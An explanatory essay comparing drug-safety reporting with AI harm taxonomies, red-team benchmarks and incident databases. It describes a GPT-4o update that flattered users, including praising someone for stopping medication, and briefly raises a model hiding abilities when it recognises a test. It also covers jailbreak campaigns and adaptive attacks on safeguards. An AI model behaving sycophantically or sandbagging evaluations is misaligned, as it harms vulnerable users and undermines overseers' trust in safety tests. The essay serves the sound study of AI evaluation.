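# Grounding AI harm taxonomies in real-world adverse event reporting data

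## Drug-safety reporting, AI incident databases and lists of AI harms

An AI harm taxonomy is an organized list of the kinds of harm that an AI system may cause. Developers use these lists to plan the tests they run before releasing a model, and researchers use them to sort the harmful events that happen afterwards. Researchers wrote most of the testing lists by anticipating what could go wrong. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve a medicine based on trials, then collect reports of harm from patients, doctors and companies, and add to the medicine's list of known side effects as the evidence builds up.

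Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful behavior, usually before release. Help with making biological weapons is a standard category on the lists that developers use for this, and testers could think of it before anyone was harmed. The public learned of another harm because Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, spoke to the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. She had agreed to let an AI scribe transcribe her first appointment with a urologist, and the software reportedly added a false claim to her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page listed the case in September 2026 as Incident 1695. A red-team list might well include false statements in general, but it is much less likely to include a false statement about illegal drugs in a record that the patient's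 next doctor will read and probably believe.

### Why regulators watch medicines after approval

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines already in use. Its basic unit is the adverse event, a harmful occurrence after someone uses a product, whether or not the product caused it. Regulators need pharmacovigilance because pre-approval trials are small compared with the population that will eventually take the drug. These trials usually have at most about 3,000 participants, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024).

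Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it. A trial of 3,000 people has a (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%, chance of including no cases. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure. When a trial of that size finds no cases of a side effect, it only rules out, with 95% confidence, a risk higher than about 1 in 1,000. European product information classes a side effect as rare when it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, so the trial can miss a side effect anywhere in that range.

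Bigger trials would fix only part of this. Trials also tend to leave out the very young, the very old, people with several illnesses and people taking other drugs, all of whom may take the medicine once it is on sale. Trials also run for a limited time, and *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) lists delayed harms, along with rare ones, among those that may become apparent only after widespread use.

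Thalidomide persuaded governments to set up systems for collecting reports of suspected drug harms. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it, often for morning sickness. It left about 10,000 children with malformed limbs and other defects. In 1961 two doctors working separately, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, connected the defects with the drug. McBride wrote a letter of a few lines to *The Lancet*, describing what he had seen and asking whether other doctors had seen it too. His letter was in effect a spontaneous report, meaning an unsolicited report of a suspected harm from someone who encountered it. Most doctors had seen at most one or two cases, and they had no central office to report them to.

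National reporting schemes followed within a few years. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964. *SurVigilance* (Mukhopadhyay and Markatou, 2025) lists databases with reports going back to 1965 in New Zealand, 1968 in Denmark and 1971 in Australia. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) began its Programme for International Drug Monitoring. Member countries pool their reports through the programme so that a harm too rare to stand out in one country might stand out in the combined data.

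### From one report to a regulator's decision

A patient in the United States who develops a severe blistering rash two weeks after starting a new drug can report it through MedWatch, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reporting program. Her caregiver, doctor, hospital or the drug's manufacturer can also report it. If she phones the manufacturer instead, US rules require the company to pass serious cases on to the FDA.

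According to Balendran and colleagues, the report describes the rash and gives the drug's name, dose, dates of use, batch number and the reason for taking it. It also records any other drugs she was taking, how her doctors treated the reaction, how it turned out and who is reporting. The rash then needs a standard name, since one reporter may write "blisters" and another may write a Latin diagnosis. The FDA uses terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), an international vocabulary of medical terms, so that her case can be grouped with similar ones.

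Safety reviewers then look for a signal, meaning a pattern in the reports that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and deserves investigation. The FDA publishes potential signals every quarter in its series *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks Identified*. Publication doesn't mean that the agency has concluded that the drug causes the harm. Further studies, often using medical records, may confirm or refute the link. If the link holds up, the regulator can have the manufacturer change the label or, more rarely, take the drug off the market. The label is medicine's closest equivalent to a harm taxonomy for a single product, and it keeps changing as long as the product is on sale.

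Four databases come up again and again in this field:

- FAERS, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, covers drugs and biologic products such as antibodies. Lakhan counted 32,815,201 reports in it on March 11, 2026, of which 8.8% involved a death and another 54.6% were otherwise serious. Consumers sent 48% of them. Healthcare professionals account for 48.8%, but that figure also includes reports that manufacturers sent in.
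- VAERS, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, covers vaccines. The FDA runs it together with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.
- MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, covers medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes must report to it, while patients and clinicians may. Chen (2026), in *FDA MAUDE Trends 2020–2025*, an analysis on a trade website, counted 14.4 million reports over those six years.
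- VigiBase is the WHO programme's pooled database. By October 2025 it held more than 30 million reports, by Mukhopadhyay and Markatou's account, and it draws on more than 100 countries.

These totals overlap because national authorities forward their reports to VigiBase. They also measure different things. Lakhan's figure counts reports, not patients, and includes some duplicates.

On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace seven databases that together handled about 6 million reports a year. FAERS still stores drug reports, but the public now sees it under the AEMS name. For vaccines, the change mostly affects how reports are displayed. Fiscus notes in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* that the VAERS website, reporting channels and reporting requirements did not change. The FDA planned to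 move MAUDE by the end of May, but the search page of its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* was still online in late July, offering monthly updates.

### What a single report is worth

A report in any of these databases records a suspicion. The FDA warns AEMS users that the reports are unverified, that many are duplicates or incomplete, and that the illness being treated, another drug or something else may have caused the event. The agency says a report contains "only the reporter's observations and opinions". Companies can deny that their device was at fault when they file a device report, because under US regulations a report is not an admission of fault.

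Regulators deliberately require little evidence for a report. The European Medicines Agency asks people to report a suspected side effect even when it is unclear whether the medicine caused it (*Reporting suspected side effects*, 2026). Thalidomide shows why. McBride couldn't have proved from the births he had attended that the drug caused birth defects, so if reports had required proof, he could not have filed one. Device rules go further and cover some events in which nobody was harmed. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

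Raw report counts are misleading, however. Humira, an arthritis drug, had more reports than any other product in Lakhan's analysis (662,612), but very many people have taken it for a long time, so the total doesn't show that it is the most dangerous drug. Lakhan lists prescribing frequency, years on the market and reporting habits among the factors that drive such totals, and notes that publicity and lawsuits can also increase reporting. The database has no reliable figure for how many people took each drug, so nobody can turn its counts into rates.

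Many harms also never reach the databases, and some that do are poorly recorded. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports on a study in *The BMJ* which found that nearly 12,000 adverse events were hidden because manufacturers' summary reports, each of which can cover many events, described them as single cases. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* page warns against using device reports to calculate event rates, track them over time or compare devices. So, after half a century of practice, drug and device regulators use reports to decide what to investigate and rely on other evidence to reach conclusions.

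### The AI counterparts

AI has no general counterpart to MedWatch. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and California requires reports from developers of the most advanced models. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe these duties as narrow and fragmented. Neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive. As of May 2026, the only other jurisdiction they found with a law requiring or encouraging AI-specific incident reports was New York, whose law was due to take effect in 2027. Balendran and colleagues note that a hospital doctor who spots an AI system's error may have no effective way to report it.

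The public record consists of AI incident databases, which are compiled mostly from news coverage. Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. The three best-known databases each define the term slightly differently.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects records of alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that implicate an AI system. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide which ones to include. The database lists incidents separately from the articles and documents about them, which it calls reports. In late September 2026, incident numbers had reached 1697 and report numbers 7977, an average of between four and five reports per incident if the numbering has no large gaps.

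The five incidents then at the top of its home page show how broadly "implicate" can be interpreted. One was Rebecca Green's. In two others, police officers had used license-plate readers to track women they were or had been involved with. A Florida man had allegedly used AI tools to make sexual images of a former neighbor, and a man on trial in Zürich had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on three small boys. The harm came from a software error in only one of the five. The sources were television stations, a Swiss newspaper, the ABC and a district attorney's press release. The entry on one of the police officers is dated September 16, 2026, but rests on a story that a Kansas station ran in October 2022.

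The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so AIM classes as a hazard a near miss that the AIID would record as an incident.

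The OECD calls AIM an automated monitor of media discourse and still labels it a beta version. Software finds news articles and groups them into events, which makes the collection much larger than one that editors compile by hand. Balendran and colleagues reported in 2024 that 10,196 AI incidents and hazards had come to light since 2014. They use the OECD's terms, so the figure most likely comes from AIM, which has kept growing since. AIM measures media coverage, and the OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more of it while their share of all AI news has fallen.

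AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, has the loosest inclusion criteria. It accepts entries about simple algorithms and automated systems that many people wouldn't call AI, and it covers public controversies about a system as well as specific harmful events. Charlie Pownall, a communications specialist, started it in 2019. Contributors compile it from news reports and other public documents, and it had more than a thousand entries by 2024.

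These collections are tiny compared with the drug databases. FAERS received 2,359,318 reports in 2022, or about 6,500 a day. That daily figure is several times the number of incidents the AIID has ever recorded. The gap is somewhat less meaningful than it looks, because more than a third of FAERS reports describe events that weren't serious and would never make the news.

How cases get into a database probably matters more than how many it holds. A drug report usually starts with someone close to the event, who fills in a form with set questions. An AI incident record usually starts with an editor who thinks the story will interest readers. It therefore includes the details a journalist wanted, such as the victim's name and what she felt, but often omits the software version or the settings in use. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms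 and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse ones.

### Two uses for a list of harms

A harm taxonomy can be used to plan tests or to sort events, and each use needs different categories. A red team needs categories that describe behavior it can try to provoke, such as giving instructions for a weapon or making up facts in a summary of a medical appointment. Someone sorting incidents works from a news story and needs categories that describe what happened to people. AIM lets users filter events by harm type, including death, injury, psychological, economic, reputational and environmental harm, and harm to human rights. Rebecca Green's case would probably go under psychological or reputational harm there, while a tester would file it under fabrication, or perhaps under errors in medical settings.

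Medicine has mostly avoided this split. Clinical trials and post-approval reports both use MedDRA terms, so a rash gets the same code in either, and anyone can check whether a reported reaction also appeared in the trials. AI has no such shared vocabulary, so comparing what developers tested for with what later went wrong requires translating between lists, which takes many judgment calls.

Researchers disagree about where harm categories should come from. One view is that developers should write them before deployment, because some harms would be too severe to wait for a first report. Another is that they should come from recorded harms, because people use AI systems in ways and places that no panel of experts will think of. A third view is that analysts should treat AI incident reports as drug regulators treat theirs, as incomplete and unproven suspicions that become informative when analyzed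 with methods built for that kind of data. Balendran and colleagues argue for this view in healthcare, where it is called "algorithmovigilance".

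## The case for harm categories written before deployment

People who want AI harm categories written before deployment are asking for something like the trials a drug must pass before approval. A developer would decide which harms are unacceptable, test the model for each one, and fix or withhold the model if it fails.

### Where the categories come from

The people who write these lists draw on earlier research, law, company policy and their own judgment. Research alone offers far more categories than anyone could test. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) counts more than 1,700 risks in published frameworks. Law already defines some harms, such as fraud and defamation. Company policies tend to cover the most severe harms. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's promise to track whether its models give novices meaningful help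 in creating biological threats, and similar promises by Anthropic and Google about weapons and cyberattacks.

Experts then decide what to leave out. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index whose first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons. The firm, which benchmarks AI models, left out bias and manipulation because the right response to them is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. All three fall within the broader risk taxonomy it wrote with NVIDIA and Microsoft, so the omissions reflect what the firm felt ready to score.

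The first large red-teaming projects used much rougher categories. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Ethan Perez had one language model write questions for a chatbot, then used a classifier (a program trained to sort text) to find tens of thousands of offensive replies. The same year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to attack language models by hand. The attackers mostly chose their own topics, and the researchers labeled a sample of the attacks by type of harm afterwards. Anthropic published nearly 39,000 attacks. Stanford researchers later included some of them in *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of safety tests that they ran on 24 models.

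### From a category to a grade

AILuminate is probably the most widely backed list in use today. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies and universities. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* puts the number of models tested so far at 109. Other firms have also adopted the list: Akka's *Hazard reference*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, uses it as the main way to label tests. It has 12 categories in three groups:

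- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
- Contextual hazards, which matter in some products and not in others: sexual content, and specialized advice on elections, money, health or law.

A working group chose the hazards in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers. The paper acknowledges that the group wrote its prompts and guidelines in line with US cultural norms and held no public comment period.

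For each category, the group defined which responses are acceptable. In the indiscriminate weapons category, for example, a model may describe such weapons and how people have made or used them, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse making one.

Three contractors then wrote the prompts. The official test has 12,000, with 1,000 per category, and developers get a separate practice set of the same size. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright how to do something harmful, such as make a bomb. Others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and adds an excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't tune their models to them.

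The model gives one reply to each prompt, with no follow-up. Under the scoring guidelines, general information that anyone could look up is usually fine, and a character in a story may say things that the model itself may not. A reply fails if it gives obscure technical details that would enable the crime, or pulls public information together into a plan of action. Several language models judge the replies jointly. They were trained on replies labeled by a majority vote of three human raters. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they also flag many harmless replies.

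The grade depends on the percentage of replies that break the rules. For most grades, MLCommons compares this percentage with a reference system's, which is based on the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. If the reference system fails on 2% of prompts and the tested model on 1.2%, the ratio is 0.6 and the model gets a "Good". A ratio of 0.5 or less gets a "Very Good". "Excellent" requires a failure rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 failures in the official test.

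Some of the rules make scoring more consistent but less realistic. Judges check only whether specialized advice comes with a disclaimer, not whether it is correct, so a reply that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine can pass if it also tells the user to see a doctor. The test also leaves out bias, long conversations and expert attackers.

### Why write the list first?

Some harms are too severe to learn about from reports. A regulator can wait for several cases of a rash before changing a drug's label, but nobody would wait for several chemical attacks before checking whether a model gives useful advice on nerve gas. Testers can study this danger without causing harm by asking the model for instructions and having an expert read the answer. Vaccaro and colleagues propose another method, which is to measure how much the model helps people with a safe task that needs similar skills. The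 safe task may be a poor guide to the dangerous one, so they want researchers to check how well results on one task predict results on others.

Waiting for reports also turns users into test subjects. People in a drug trial have agreed to take part, and doctors monitor them and can stop the trial. Someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking of suicide has none of those protections. A fault can also reach many people before anyone reports it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurred once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. The history of thalidomide supports this argument as well as the one for reporting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts thalidomide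 among the failures that led medicine to require trials large enough to support their conclusions.

Tests are also easy to repeat, and their results include the number of attempts, which incident counts lack. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, attempts to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Comparing the models using incidents would require enough cases involving each one, plus usage figures that companies rarely publish.

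Comparisons like this require everyone to run the same tests, which developers have often failed to do. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which were used to evaluate the leading models as of March 2024. Running more of them might add less than it seems, because different benchmarks can measure much the same things. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle requests that are harmful only in context.

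Vaccaro and colleagues also worry that safety scores tend to rise as models become generally more capable, which lets developers present ordinary progress as safety progress. They add that models with strong scores still fail in public. I find the argument from severity the most convincing of the three, because there is no good way to answer it with incident reports. Unfortunately, a clean test result also proves least for severe harms.

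### What a clean result proves

If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out for medical studies in 1983, and it gives the 1-in-1,000 limit for a drug trial of 3,000 people.

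After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts per category, so a model that earns an "Excellent" in a category with no failures could still have a true failure rate three times the 0.1% limit for that grade. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The table uses Kaur's figures to show how often a model with a given failure rate would get through a test suite without a single failure. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest test suite Kaur examined has 2,100.

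| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 trials | Chance of no failures in 2,100 trials | Clean trials needed to rule out this rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Take two hypotheses: the model fails at a worrying rate p, or it fails at a lower, acceptable rate rp. Most of Kaur's examples set r to 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the worrying one. The chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n under the first hypothesis and (1 − rp)^n under the second. Dividing the first by the second gives

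Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

A clean result should multiply the odds that the model is the worrying one by Λ. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, Λ is about 0.07, so someone who started at even odds should now put the chance of a worrying model at about 7%. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50% to about 44%.

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of prompts needed to reduce the odds to a chosen fraction τ of their starting value, roughly −ln(τ)/[p(1 − r)]. Kaur bases τ on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one should want the odds cut by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials if the worrying rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

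Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials. Even with that many, a clean result lowers the odds by less than half if the worrying rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that models help with any particular weapon this rarely, since nobody has good measurements of how often they do.

### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. If a model fails 1% of the time, seven of the eight suites are large enough that it would have less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. If it fails 0.1% of the time, none of the suites meets that standard, and the model would have a 73.1% chance of getting through StrongREJECT's 313 prompts without a failure. For failures as rare as 1 in 100,000, the largest suite has less than a hundredth of the trials it would need.

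Comparing two models is harder still. If one model fails 1% of the time and a new version fails half as often, the suites would have a 14.9% to 59.3% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

Kaur's audit took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates, basing one of them on Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming paper. Two of the suites don't measure whether models produce harmful replies. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The audit's general conclusion still holds because it depends mainly on sample size, but the audit provides little evidence about which suites are good.

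Real tests are probably weaker than the calculations imply, because their prompts aren't independent. Writers often produce many variants of one idea, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. By Kaur's estimate, if prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. The prompts may also differ from what people type. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But most of those queries were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tests resemble real attacks.

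### Can better testers find rare failures?

Good red teamers change their approach in response to what the model does, rather than sending random prompts and counting failures. Ghosh and colleagues report that in an early trial for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval used software that rewrote its prompts based on the results, and the success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. MLCommons has since built a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test.

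Kaur accepts much of this reply. For an adaptive attack, the formula stays the same, but p becomes the chance that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and rp the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If these chances are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed test with a worrying rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

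These numbers are illustrations, and Kaur attaches two conditions to them. First, the campaign has to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failure is no evidence that a model is safe, so testers need to know how often the campaign works against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories often have such models but almost never publish the result. Second, a campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, because each message depends on the ones before. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. By Kaur's rule, the contest had far fewer than 5.7 million independent trials.

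Kaur says the most important open question for these results is how well adaptive testing works on rare harms. The uncertainty would be greater if a model recognized a test and hid its abilities, because a failed attack would then be weaker evidence about what the model can do.

Another approach is to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to turn up. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much single answers miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five models and took each model's most likely answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. (This also shows that 100,000 trials isn't a hard limit, since they drew more than 3 million answers per model, though from only 313 prompts.)

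They then altered the models' internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered models, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Liu and colleagues similarly reduce the number of samples needed, but without building an unsafe version of the model. They pause the model partway through its answers, duplicate those that seem to be heading toward a harmful result, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to keep the estimate unbiased.

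Both methods avoid the rule of three, which applies to counting failures in ordinary samples. But they need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models. They also estimate the failure rate for a particular prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change its rate by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues therefore use extreme value statistics to predict the worst results on untried prompts. That helps with new requests similar to the ones tested, but I doubt it would help with a kind of request that nobody thought to include.

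For the rarest and most severe harms, Kaur wants developers to stop relying on clean test results and look for other evidence. One candidate is the uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a dangerous task, or a safe substitute, with the model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and the two together, then dividing the joint score by the score of people alone. A result of 5 means the model made people five times as effective. An uplift study doesn't depend on catching a one-in-a-million reply, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing studies had too few participants and often lacked a proper control group. Researchers also have to choose the task before they recruit anyone, so an uplift study can only measure a harm that someone has already identified.

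## The case for harm categories drawn from recorded harms

Someone has to notice a harm before anyone can test for it, and that person often has no expertise in AI. They may never have chosen to deal with the system, such as a loan applicant whose bank scores applications with an algorithm. Supporters of incident-based categories want developers to start from what such people have already experienced. One of their main examples is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within a week of its release.

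### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

One of the changes affected the model's training. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's responses and adjust the model so that high-scoring ones become more likely. OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Users sometimes favor replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

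Users soon began posting examples online. In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken described a Reddit user who said they had told ChatGPT about stopping their medication. It reportedly replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* mentions that it similarly reassured people who said they had harmed animals. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that other users showed the model endorsing conspiracy theories. Some of these users were trying to provoke bad replies, as a red team would. OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case but confirmed the general pattern, saying the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

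By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025). According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

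Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of math, coding and chat had good results, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the A/B test liked it.

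Dai and colleagues use the episode to argue that individual reports reveal "unknown unknowns", which overstates the case a little. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior, explicitly discouraged it. An expert writing a test list in early 2025 could easily have included it. Users supplied evidence that it was happening and was serious enough to justify a rollback.

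Some kinds of user feedback are also poor evidence of harm. Thumbs-up ratings probably helped cause the problem, and the people in the A/B test liked a model that other users soon complained about. A rating records only whether a reply pleased someone, whereas the Reddit post about medication described what the reply encouraged a person to do.

### What OpenAI added to its tests

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release. On October 27, 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, including signs of psychosis and mania, to the baseline safety tests for future models.

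The April episode probably wasn't the only reason. In May and June, *Rolling Stone* and *The New York Times* had reported on people who developed delusions during long exchanges with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update can't fully explain them. But these harms also came to light through the people who lived with them.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model from August with an updated version from October. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on the emotional reliance test and from 27.3% to 92.6% on the mental health test. These were the August model's two lowest scores across the 13 categories of disallowed content. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low scores and means they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.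 Still, the gains suggest that a developer can improve a lot on a harm once it starts measuring it.

Both categories still appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its August update, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September. In the current tests, a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to its replies, and OpenAI reports the percentage of the model's messages that comply with its policies. A single-reply test such as AILuminate would miss a problem that develops only over a long exchange.

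### Building a taxonomy from incidents

Building a whole taxonomy from incidents takes longer than adding a category or two. Researchers collect cases, label (or "code") the harm in each one, merge overlapping labels, and check whether different people choose the same labels for the same case.

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, based harm categories on recorded harms in the AIAAIC database. Their working group of more than 25 volunteers began in June 2023 and had over 1,500 recorded incidents and issues to draw on. Before writing a first version, the group surveyed about 50 people on their use of the database, compared existing taxonomies and consulted human rights charters. Outside experts then commented on the draft.

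Between February and April 2024, the volunteers labeled 39 incidents over nine rounds of coding, producing more than 1,000 annotations. They could assign several harms to the same incident. After each round, they looked for cases where they had disagreed and revised the definitions.

Percentage agreement is a poor measure for this work, because people who guess will agree some of the time. The group used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

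α = 1 − D_o/D_e

For yes-or-no labels, D_o is the share of paired answers that disagree, and D_e is the share that would disagree if someone shuffled all the answers at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people decide whether each of ten incidents involved a privacy harm, and they disagree about two. If half of their 20 answers are "yes", D_e is 0.53 and alpha is 0.62. If only four of the 20 are "yes", D_e is 0.34 and alpha drops to 0.41, even though they still agree on eight incidents. Coders therefore have to agree more often on a rare harm to get the same alpha. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

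Categories such as emotional reliance may not reach that standard. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies to distressed users were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If desirable and undesirable replies were equally common, that would be an alpha of about 0.42 to 0.54. The clinicians were judging replies rather than classifying incidents, but a coder would have similar difficulty deciding when attachment to a chatbot becomes a harm.

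The finished taxonomy has nine types of harm, which the group divided into 69 specific harms:

- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

Abercrombie and colleagues report that nobody outside their group had tested their taxonomy, and that the hundreds of hours of work it took may not be sustainable.

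Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a framework for coding AI incidents. It separates tangible harms, such as injury, from intangible ones, and harms that have happened from harms that might happen. CSET meant others to adapt the framework, and a team at MIT has done so. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, part of its AI Incident Tracker, sorts the incidents in the AI Incident Database into 13 categories. Ten are based on CSET's, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's grasp of what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

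Eight of the nine taxonomies that Abercrombie and colleagues compared in 2024 already included psychological harm. CSET's did not, so someone using its original categories would have had no obvious place for the harm that a sycophantic chatbot does to a distressed user.

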